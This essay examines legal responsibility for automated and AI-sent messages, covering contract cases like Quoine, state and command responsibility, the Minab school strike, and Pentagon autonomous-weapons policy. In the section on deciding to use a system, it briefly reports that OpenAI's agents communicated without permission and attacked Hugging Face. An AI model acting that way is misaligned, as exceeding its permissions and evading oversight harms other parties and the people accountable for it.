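Logs can provide a little more evidence about whether a person had time to refuse. They can record when a request for approval appeared, what text was on the screen and when the person clicked. If Ruiz approved 40 requests in one minute, she had a second and a half for each, which is strong evidence that she couldn't have judged them. A long pause proves much less, because she may have spent it on the telephone. Whether she, the factory or the software's supplier must answer for a wrong report is a question of law.

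## Who answers in law: the organisation, the state and the individual

Suppose Ana Ruiz's agents had not only reported the solvent spill but also hired a firm to clean it up. The firm could normally hold the factory to the deal, even if nobody at the factory had seen the order. Contract law has fairly settled rules for machine-sent messages, but the law is much less settled when a false message gets people killed.

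What a claimant or prosecutor has to prove depends on who is being held responsible. An organisation may have to honour a contract, a state may owe reparation, and a person may go to prison. Convicting a person requires the most proof, because a prosecutor normally has to show what the accused knew or intended.

### Contracts that no person read

Contract law starts from the idea that anyone who sets up a machine to make deals has agreed to those deals in advance. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a judgment on trades between two computer programs, traces this idea through English cases. In 1971 Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of an automatic ticket machine makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money. In 2007 an English court held that insurers had to honour policies their software had issued, even if the insurers did not yet know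 about them.

A 2005 United Nations convention on electronic contracts applies the same principle internationally. UNCITRAL explains that a contract made by an automated system can be enforceable even if no person reviewed the system's individual actions. The drafters assumed that each party would program or run its own system, or have someone do so for it, so a system's messages counted as messages from the party it operated for.

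Companies now often rent systems that others design and operate, so the 2024 model law attributes a message to the person who uses the system. UNCITRAL's official guide lists facts that can help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not have known about the particular message.

In the clean-up example, all three facts point to the factory. The delivery company that runs agent C only passed the order on. If a software fault had made the agents hire ten firms instead of one, the factory might be able to recover its losses from the supplier, but the model law leaves that claim to other rules. Under the model law, a company also can't escape the consequences of breaking the law merely because it used an automated system.

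A model law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. Meanwhile, businesses can settle the matter in their own contracts, and standard wording may become available. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted terms in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute had not approved them as of May.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

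Even when it is clear whose message it was, a court may still have to decide whether an absurd deal should stand. In *Quoine*, five judges had to decide whether to uphold trades that no person had chosen to make.

1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords. It forgot to make matching changes to its own trading program, which by its estimate made about 98 per cent of the trades that kept the market supplied with orders.
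2. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges and stopped producing new orders.
3. Software belonging to a trading firm, B2C2, found too few orders from which to calculate a price. It fell back on a built-in price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.
4. Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.
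5. On 19 April the exchange matched those orders with B2C2's offers in 13 trades. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the two customers had bought in error and that B2C2 had known, or should have known, about the mistake. But nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades until they were over.

Four of the five judges therefore examined what the programmer knew. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written the software's rules. The software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so he had in effect set the price beforehand. The majority asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a party making a mistake would ever accept that price, and whether he had meant to profit from the mistake. They also took into account anything he learned up to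 the time of the trades, so a firm that discovers a fault and lets its software keep exploiting it gets no protection.

Boonen had included the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority found that he had not foreseen the chain of failures, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. The majority also held that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the deal. That holding alone was probably enough to defeat part of Quoine's case.

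Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. Boonen's email to Quoine the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", was good evidence of this. Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since it could do so without harming anyone else. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. The majority replied that the traders had chosen a system in which nobody checked the terms before a trade went through, so judges should not add that check afterwards.

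Mance's result seems fairer, because B2C2 recognised at once that its windfall came from a breakdown. The majority's rule makes it easier to know in advance which trades will stand. But that rule depends on a programmer having chosen the output, and a company that trains an AI agent may have had no particular output in mind. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for such systems.

The model law's optional article on surprising outcomes would not clearly resolve the disagreement, because it doesn't specify when B2C2 must have known that the customers did not expect the trades. B2C2 probably keeps the bitcoin if only its knowledge at the moment of the trade counts, but probably doesn't if its knowledge the next morning also counts.

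### When a military message is the state's act

Unlike the traders in *Quoine*, who had agreed to deal through computers, people hit by a missile because of a false message have made no agreement, so their claims depend on law other than contract.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of customary law. Under these articles, a state is responsible for an act or omission that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Article 4 attributes the conduct of any state organ, such as the army, to the state. Under Article 7, this holds even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided it acts in an official capacity.

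Under the articles on state responsibility, the army is an organ of the state, and running the radar is something the army does. The radar doesn't need to be an organ itself, and it isn't one, because the articles refer to persons and entities. If a faulty update makes the radar order a launcher to fire, the government cannot defend itself by showing that no officer authorised the order. Article 7 also rules out the defence that a soldier disobeyed orders by changing the radar's rules.

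The answer can change if someone else ran the radar or sent the message.

| Source of the false message | Is the message the state's conduct? |
|---|---|
| The army's own radar | Yes, under article 4 |
| A soldier on duty who altered the radar's rules against orders | Yes, under articles 4 and 7 |
| A contractor whom national law empowers to run air surveillance for the state | Yes, under articles 5 and 7, even if the contractor exceeds its powers |
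| A contractor without such powers, working on the army's instructions or under its control | Yes, under article 8, but less certain if the contractor clearly went beyond the job |
| An intruder who forged the message | No, unless the intruder was working for the state |
| An ally's radar | No, it is the ally's conduct |

The strike is a separate act. If the army's own crew or launcher carried it out, the strike is the state's conduct in all of these cases, including the forgery.

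Showing that the strike breached an obligation is much harder. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. A government could accept that its crew fired, but argue that they had made the feasible checks and reasonably believed the target was military. Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake breaches the law. The government's case would be stronger if the crew had been deceived by a forgery that no available check could have detected, and weaker if the government had known about a security flaw for a year.

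Under article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible only if it knows the circumstances of that act. If an ally's radar sent a false track that caused a wrongful strike, and the ally did not know the track was false, it would usually escape responsibility under that article.

Even a strong claim may not succeed, because the victims' own government usually has to bring it, and many states have not accepted the jurisdiction of a court that could hear it.

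### Why a radar is not a subordinate

When a military system kills the wrong people, many observers look to the commander to answer for it. Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for certain crimes committed by their forces. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires that the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used "had reason to know", a slightly narrower test than "should have known".

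| Element | Soldiers kill prisoners | A radar sends a false track |
|---|---|---|
| Superior and subordinate | The commander can give the soldiers orders and enforce them | The commander can switch the radar off, but equipment cannot commit a crime |
| Knowledge or reason to know | Reports of earlier killings warn of more crimes | Reports of earlier false tracks warn of a fault |
| Failure to prevent or punish | The commander could stop and arrest the soldiers | The commander could repair the radar, but has nobody to punish |

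The most serious obstacle to applying command responsibility is the lack of an underlying crime. Adding people to the chain doesn't remove this obstacle, because a crew who honestly believed a false track have probably not committed a war crime either. The doctrine would apply if a soldier had deliberately written a rule that labelled civilian vehicles as hostile and the commander had ignored complaints about it.

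Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, observes that many people see the commander's responsibility as a cure-all. The lawyer Alessandra Spadaro objects in the title of a 2023 article that "A Weapon is No Subordinate". That seems right, because treating a machine as a soldier would suggest that it made its mistakes by itself, which draws attention away from the people who set it up.

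Prosecutors could instead charge the commander directly for deploying the system. That charge does not require a guilty subordinate, but Bo explains that each part of it is still difficult to prove.

- *The act.* If the system failed, it may be unclear whether the attack counts as an act of the commander who switched it on.
- *The intent.* An ICC decision of 2008 requires direct intent for war crimes such as attacking civilians. Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on whether the accused knew of a risk. The Yugoslavia tribunal had already accepted recklessness in the *Galić* case in 2003.
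- *The cause.* A programmer's choice may come years before the deaths. Courts would probably ask whether the developer or user could foresee the harm, and an opaque AI system may make even that impossible to establish.

Bo also expects more charges based on omissions, such as failing to supervise a system. When she wrote, no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so these are predictions. Direct liability fits machine-sent messages better than command responsibility does, but it will mostly apply to commanders who ignored clear warnings.

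Military discipline reaches further than criminal law. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler gives the example of a U.S. Navy captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another through negligence. The Navy relieves her of command anyway, which it can do on far less proof than a criminal court would need to convict her. When officers insist that a commander is always responsible, they usually mean this disciplinary responsibility.

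### The argument that nobody is responsible

Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be blamed for what certain machines do. Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use.
3. Its manufacturer and operator therefore cannot fully foresee or control what it does.
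4. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for behaviour they could neither foresee nor control.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow adds two premises about war.

5. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths.
6. The machine cannot answer for them, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

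Sparrow considers the programmers and the commander as well. If the programmers warned that the weapon might choose the wrong targets, whoever used it accepted that risk. But the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choice. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

The argument covers fewer machine-sent messages than its wide use in debates about AI might suggest. Its second premise is false for NORAD's line tests and Knight's router, which followed fixed rules that people had written and could have tested. An AI agent comes closer to meeting it, even if its model doesn't learn while in use, because nobody can list all the messages it might send.

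### Answering for the decision to use it

The first premise is the easiest to attack. A driver who ignores worn brakes cannot foresee which pedestrian the car will hit, but is still to blame for driving it. By the same reasoning, a commander who knows that a system produces false tracks can be responsible for using it, even without predicting any particular one.

Filler argues that commanders may not legally or ethically use a system if they cannot reliably understand how it will behave in the situation at hand, and that those who authorise it anyway remain culpable. The majority in *Quoine* reasoned similarly about mistakes. "Programmers are not expected to be prophets", they wrote, but a programmer could still have known about the type of mistake that later occurred.

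OpenAI's agents are a good test of this reply. Nobody could have predicted the 70,000 messages that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. But after the warning signs in May and June, the company could have foreseen that agents would communicate without permission, though perhaps not that they would attack another company.

The reply is less convincing if the commander had good reason to trust the system. If a weapon had passed every review required by the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons and came with a reassuring error rate, the reviewers and testers would have more to explain than the commander. Filler accepts that when nobody has time to intervene during the attack, responsibility moves towards the people who design the rules and limits.

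Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, thinks critics exaggerate the gap in criminal responsibility, because soldiers also kill civilians through honest mistakes for which nobody is criminally guilty. He argues that the gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects such weapons to identify targets more accurately than people. Bo replies that armies publish too little about human errors for anyone to make that comparison, and that the existing gap is not acceptable either. Heller is right that an honest mistake has rarely been a crime, but his prediction about accuracy still needs evidence.

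### Sharing responsibility, or making the state pay

Bo argues that responsibility should be shared among everyone who shaped the result. Programmers choose what a system looks for, workers label its training data, reviewers approve it and operators act on its output. One person's mistake often leads to another's, so investigators who look for a single cause may miss most of what went wrong.

Bo warns that responsibility may become so diffuse that it effectively disappears. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how this already happens in air strikes. The analyst feels that the commander forced an unrealistically low casualty estimate, while the commander believes the strike relied on good information, so each can honestly feel blameless. Bo does not offer a method for dividing responsibility, which investigators would need. A sensible start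 would be to name in advance who answers for the training data, who for the reporting rule and who for the decision to connect the system to a weapon.

In *War Torts* (2022), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes that states should pay for civilian harm from both unlawful and lawful attacks, which would make it unnecessary to find a guilty person. She points out that civilians harmed in war currently have no individual remedy under international law, and that nobody is liable if the attack was lawful.

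Her proposal suits machine-sent messages well. The families would have to connect the attack to a state, but they would not need to explain why the software mislabelled a helicopter or settle whether the crew's mistake was reasonable. The proposal would also give governments a financial reason to fix systems that produce false tracks.

Payment without fault has two weaknesses. States would have to agree to it, and those that carry out the most air strikes have the least reason to do so. Rich states might also come to regard the payments as an ordinary cost of war, without any official ever having to explain a decision. It would work best alongside investigations of individuals.

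### Blame that falls on the nearest person

In some accidents, the wrong person gets the blame. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" and found it in the history of aviation. As Bo recounts, control over flights gradually moved to automated systems, but responsibility stayed with the pilots.

Military operators may be in the same position. Bo cites a report in +972 Magazine about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to mark people in Gaza as targets. One source told the magazine that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and gave each target about 20 seconds, mainly to check that the person was male. If such a target turned out to be a civilian, the person named on the approval would have had no real chance to find that out.

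A log that names only the person who approved the strike makes this kind of blame more likely. Before holding operators responsible, an investigator should find out how long they had to decide, what was on their screens and whether they could have refused without being punished. If they had 20 seconds, saw only a coordinate and could not have refused without punishment, most of the responsibility lies with the people who designed the procedure.

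### One false track under each test

These rules can all be applied to one invented case. An army radar wrongly labels a rescue helicopter as a hostile drone and automatically reports it to a missile crew. The crew cannot see the helicopter and have 20 seconds to decide whether to fire. They fire, and five people die. Major Lind signed the rule under which the radar reports directly to the crew. Three weeks before the shooting, a contractor updated the identification software. The radar then made the same mistake in two exercises, and reports on both were in Lind's inbox when the crew fired.

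| Who might answer | Likely result | Fact that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The state | The strike is its conduct and probably a breach, because the army had two warnings and did not fix the fault | The army had no warnings and no time for further checks |
| The battery commander, under command responsibility | Not liable, because no subordinate committed a crime | A soldier mislabelled the helicopter on purpose and the commander knew about the plan |
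| The crew | Not criminally liable, because they believed the target was a drone | They had recognised the helicopter before firing |
| Major Lind, under direct liability | Unlikely to be convicted | She had read both reports and left the rule in force, and the court accepts recklessness |
| The contractor | May owe the army money, depending on their contract | The army had ordered the faulty change itself |
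| The state, under Crootof's proposal | Pays the families even if it broke no rule | The state never agreed to the scheme |

The result for Lind depends heavily on the records. A log showing that she opened both reports would be strong evidence that she knew about the fault. If the army stored only the track and the launch time, a prosecutor could not prove that she knew, and the records would show only the crew's decision.

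If the launcher had fired on receipt of the radar's message, there would be no crew to blame, but the state would still be responsible for the strike on the same grounds. The investigation of individuals would focus on whoever had connected the radar to a launcher that needed no human order, and on what that person knew about the radar's errors.

### What is known about Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It was the first day of joint American and Israeli attacks on the country. Commentators soon asked whether AI had helped choose the target, but public evidence has not settled the question.

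Even the number of deaths is uncertain. Kurdistan24's *In the Rubble of an Iranian School, a Father's Grief* reports that 120 students died, along with teachers and bystanders. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students died, a figure Reuters could not confirm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Anchetă în SUA după atacul asupra unei școli de fete din Iran*. Iranian authorities later counted 168 dead, according to a BBC analysis cited in Haber.ba's *BBC analiza otkrila*. Some totals include adults and others don't, which may explain part of the difference.

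The evidence that American forces hit the school is fairly strong. Republic World's *Minab Bloodshed* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported on 6 March that U.S. military investigators thought this "likely" but had not finished investigating. Reuters and the research group Bellingcat reportedly identified the weapons as American Tomahawk missiles. Israel's military said it knew of no operation in the area.

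The New York Times found that the school belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards until 2016, when the two were separated. Super Express' *Amerykańska rakieta uderzyła w szkołę dla dziewcząt?*, which relays the finding, adds that analysts thought this history could have led to a targeting mistake. An out-of-date entry in a target list would fit that explanation and would not require AI. But this is an inference from the building's history, because the target list is not public.

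The same article cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon had used Maven, a targeting system running Anthropic's Claude model, to help select targets in the war. It was not known whether Maven played any part in the Minab strike, and there is no public evidence that a machine-sent message triggered it.

News reports disagree about whether the Pentagon has finished investigating the Minab elementary school bombing. In June, Iran Herald's *Critics fear U.S. may bury the truth of Minab* (2026) carried a summary of a Guardian article saying that the Pentagon had reportedly finished the investigation but released nothing. Mabourakh (2026) made the same complaint in *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* on 10 July. Six days later, the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarised a CNN report in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026),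 saying that the final phase had not begun. Both accounts could be true if the Pentagon had finished only an earlier phase.

PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) reported in September that U.S. officials had known within hours that their own military was responsible for the strike. It cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, so the claim needs confirmation from the Pentagon's own findings.

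The state's responsibility does not depend on whether AI was used. If American forces fired the missiles, the strike was the conduct of the United States, whether the target came from an analyst, an old database or a language model. Whether the strike also breached international law depends on how carefully those forces checked what the building was.

To judge any individual, an investigator would need records that the public has not seen:

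- when the building entered the target list, and on what evidence
- the date of the newest satellite image or map that anyone consulted
- whether software proposed, ranked or located the target, and which version of the software did so
- who approved the strike, what information they had and how long they spent on it
- whether anyone raised a doubt, and who received it.

These records may exist in classified files. While they remain secret, people can blame AI or a careless analyst without producing evidence. The secrecy also protects anyone who ignored a warning and keeps suspicion on people who may have done their jobs properly.

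The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for a prompt and transparent investigation of the strike, accountability for those responsible, and compensation. The United States could compensate the families without first establishing whether AI was involved. Investigators would need the records to prosecute or clear the people who chose and approved the target.

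## What militaries and governments require of automated links

Courts and inquiries look for the responsible person after something has gone wrong, but governments also set rules before a system enters service. Most of these rules are about weapons, and few mention the messages that direct a weapon's aim.

In 2012 the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against them. The best-known version of that policy is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023).

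### Which weapons count as autonomous

The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator has to be a person. The weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is "on the loop", meaning that they watch it and can stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets on its own, and choose when to fire. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not all aircraft of a given model. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, considers this distinction the most significant clarification in the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Without it, an operator might have claimed to "select" every tank of a certain type and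 left the rest to the weapon.

The Air Force called its Golden Horde bombs semi-autonomous. Under the 2023 definition, that label is correct if the mission planner had chosen the individual targets the bombs divided among themselves, but not if the planner had only listed types of target.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch objects that it also leaves open who decides what is appropriate.

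Some vagueness is reasonable, because a crew defending a ship against thirty missiles can't consider each one, while officers planning a strike on a building usually have time to check what is inside. But an operator who has 20 seconds can't tell from the phrase whether that is enough. In practice, the officials who review the weapon have to decide.

Most autonomous weapons go through this senior review twice.

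1. *Before formal development.* The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check the design. It must leave room for human judgement, keep attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and take account of risks to anything that is not a target.
2. *Before fielding.* The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials check test results, training and legal review, and they verify that someone will monitor the system for changes that could make it fail.

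The directive exempts several kinds of weapon, the most important here being operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by "materiel targets". Scharre says this means objects such as aircraft and missiles, but not people. A crewed aircraft still counts as an object, so the restriction to materiel targets would not have kept a weapon like the Patriot from mistaking a Tornado for a missile.

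The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Under the 2012 text, three officials had to request a waiver together. Scharre points out that the 2023 version uses "or" instead of "and", so in theory any one of them can now request it. Congress has since enacted a provision on the notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

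It is hard to tell how much effect the review has. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. When campaigners asked again in 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

### When the link fails

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive required that, if communications were degraded or lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform not select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already selected.

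The 2023 directive omits that rule. It mentions "communications degradation" only as a possible cause of failure, alongside jamming and coding errors. It requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels".

The omission makes little difference for a drone designed to hunt for targets after losing its link, because the drone has an autonomous mode and therefore needs senior review unless an exemption applies. The omission matters more when a fault could cause the same behavior. Under the new rule, engineers must make that fault unlikely enough, whereas the old rule specified what the drone must not do.

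A more general rule covers some of the gap. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the intended time, area and other limits must stop or get further input from an operator. Without a link it can't get that input, so it must stop. But a drone that stays within its limits may carry on, so a weapon like Ukraine's "Terminator" drone could satisfy this particular rule while completely cut off.

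The 2023 directive also widened the exemption from senior review for supervised systems. Previously, a system qualified only if it defended a place or vehicle with people present. Scharre notes that someone there could switch off a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The exemption now includes networked defence, in which the weapon and its supervisor are in different places. The supervisor's order to stop must then be sent as a message, and whatever made the weapon malfunction may also keep the order from arriving.

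### A radar that only reports

A Sentinel radar identifies targets for other systems but carries no weapons. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, systems that are not weapon systems, and cyberspace capabilities, so it almost certainly does not cover the radar on its own.

The answer is less clear once somebody connects the radar to a launcher. The directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system", which includes the related equipment a weapon needs to work by itself. A Patriot battery's own radar fits that description well, but a satellite or a distant radar that serves six batteries fits it badly.

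| Arrangement | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| An unarmed drone sends coordinates to a gun crew, who decide whether to fire | Not to the drone |
| Software finds a target and recommends a gun, and an operator approves | Only if the software is part of the weapon system, which would then be semi-autonomous |
| A radar reports to a launcher that fires on receipt | Yes, because no operator selects the target |
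| Software breaks into an enemy network and plants false target data | No, because this is a cyberspace capability |

The directive therefore applies when a weapon acts on a message automatically, but mostly does not cover how the message was produced if a person decides whether to fire. A false report that leads a crew to fire can kill just as many people, yet the system that sent it may never have gone through a review.

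When the Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomous weapon systems, a reporter asked why it left out cyber systems. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the directive, answered that other policies governed such systems and that the department saw no need to add them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Those policies may cover software that attacks networks, but his answer doesn't address ordinary unarmed sensors.

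For the weapons it covers, the directive sets some requirements for the data they receive. Relevant staff must be able to audit a weapon's data sources, and someone must be monitoring changes in "data inputs" before the weapon is fielded. However, the directive does not list a new sensor as grounds for a new review. An army could get approval for a launcher with one radar and later connect it to fifty. Its lawyers would then have to argue about whether this had substantially changed the launcher's algorithms or operating environment.

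Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need only an update. A modest one would add new data sources to that list.

### A revision due in September 2026

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the defence secretary to complete it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year after that. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its rules.

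Under the memorandum, the new directive is to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The memorandum defines a chain of command as a "succession of individuals" through which authority passes, so a computer can't be a level of command. But it doesn't require those individuals to handle each message. It also defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which for a data link often means sending a correction after the error has arrived.

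The phrase "respects the chain of command" may be aimed at software companies as much as at software, and might simply mean that a system obeys officers even if its maker objects. The memorandum also says that no company should be able, without the government's approval, to disable or alter an AI system that American forces depend on. According to NDTV, Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon by insisting that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

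*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil-liberties group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, worried that a rushed revision might shorten testing or leave commanders less able to exercise judgement. His office published some of his questions, including how the new directive would prevent AI-enabled systems from firing on American troops, and whether the Pentagon had considered that adversaries might deliberately cause an incident with an autonomous weapon. The second question also matters for any rule on links, because planting a false track could be an easy way to cause such an incident.

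### AI that initiates actions

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. The document is unclassified but unpublished, so the public knows it only from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It says that in current systems "a human initiates actions" and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

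The quoted passages don't make clear which "actions" the doctrine covers. A mistaken request for a second satellite image causes little trouble, but if an AI system assigns a missile to the wrong target, a person who is only monitoring may not notice in time.

The same doctrine holds commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, whatever automated tools they use. A commander could therefore have to answer for a strike that a machine started. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight.

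Doctrine doesn't authorise any particular weapon. A system that worked as the document envisages would still have to satisfy Directive 3000.09.

In September, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters to speed up the military's use of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planners aim to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, which Congress is unlikely to pass this year, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Without legislation, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has, according to the planners' memo.

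The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable drones. If its drones share target data badly, someone will have to determine whether the command or the officers who used the network answer for it. It would be sensible to decide that before October.

### The Pentagon's case and its critics

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, and said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

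The statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, since the statement describes the present and the doctrine a possible future. But the statement is hard to reconcile with older weapons such as the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system, which Scharre lists among those with modes of varying autonomy. The official may have meant only newer AI, or may not have regarded missile defence as a "critical operational decision", but under either reading these systems could still endanger approaching aircraft.

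The argument for flexible rules is still serious, because missile defences can't wait for a person to approve every shot. Scharre also points out that the 2023 text bars the department from fielding an autonomous weapon without limits on both time and geography, while the old version required only a time limit.

Human Rights Watch replies that the directive prohibits nothing outright. Senior officials can approve any autonomous weapon, including one that targets people, and the deputy secretary can waive their review. The group also criticises the removal of several references to "control", including a phrase about losing control of a weapon to "unauthorized parties". A Pentagon official said the word had caused confusion about how control differs from judgement.

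The first objection is stronger than the second. The 2023 directive still requires designers to guard against unauthorised parties interfering with a weapon, so removing the word "control" did not end its protection against forged orders.

Recent evidence supports critics who doubt that the Pentagon follows its own guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October study in which GAO, Congress's auditing agency, surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it entered use. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts.

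Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which carries less force than a directive. Even so, a log is of little use if nobody is assigned to read it, as Knight Capital found with its 97 emails.

### Britain, NATO, China and the Red Cross

Britain's 2022 defence policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes AI weapons that work without meaningful human involvement suited to the context. "Suited to the context" is about as flexible as "appropriate", but the policy is firmer on accountability. It calls for clearly establishing both human responsibility and how people will control a system throughout its life.

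NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI similarly call for clear human responsibility and for systems whose workings people can trace. Traceability is important in an alliance because one country's radar track may guide another country's missile. The principles are a political commitment that each ally has to put into practice.

China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Its 2018 paper for the UN talks defined these weapons very narrowly, listing features that include no human involvement throughout the process, no means of stopping the weapon, and an ability to learn beyond what people expected. A launcher that fires on receipt of a message but can be switched off would fall outside the ban. China could therefore support the ban with little effect on its own forces.

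The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the strictest rules of the four. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. The predictability test could apply to a data link, because nobody can predict what a launcher will hit without knowing which messages it will receive, however simple the launcher's own rules are.

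### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

At the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations on rules. The conference instead asked a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. According to Anews, the experts can also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

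About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Advocacy groups put most of the blame on Russia, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had recently backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The critics' view seems more accurate, because the countries with the most advanced weapons can still refuse in 2028 and nothing restrains them until then.

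None of the agreed texts specifically covers messages between systems. The nearest is a non-binding set of eleven guiding principles from 2019. One calls for ensuring accountability by operating weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". That would rule out a network in which nobody is in charge, but it doesn't specify which messages people must see.

The experts' draft of May 2025 is more promising. It describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. A radar, a data link and a launcher could together meet that description. This would avoid the American problem of examining the launcher without the radar. The draft isn't binding, and the experts may change it before 2028.

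### Civilian rules in the European Union

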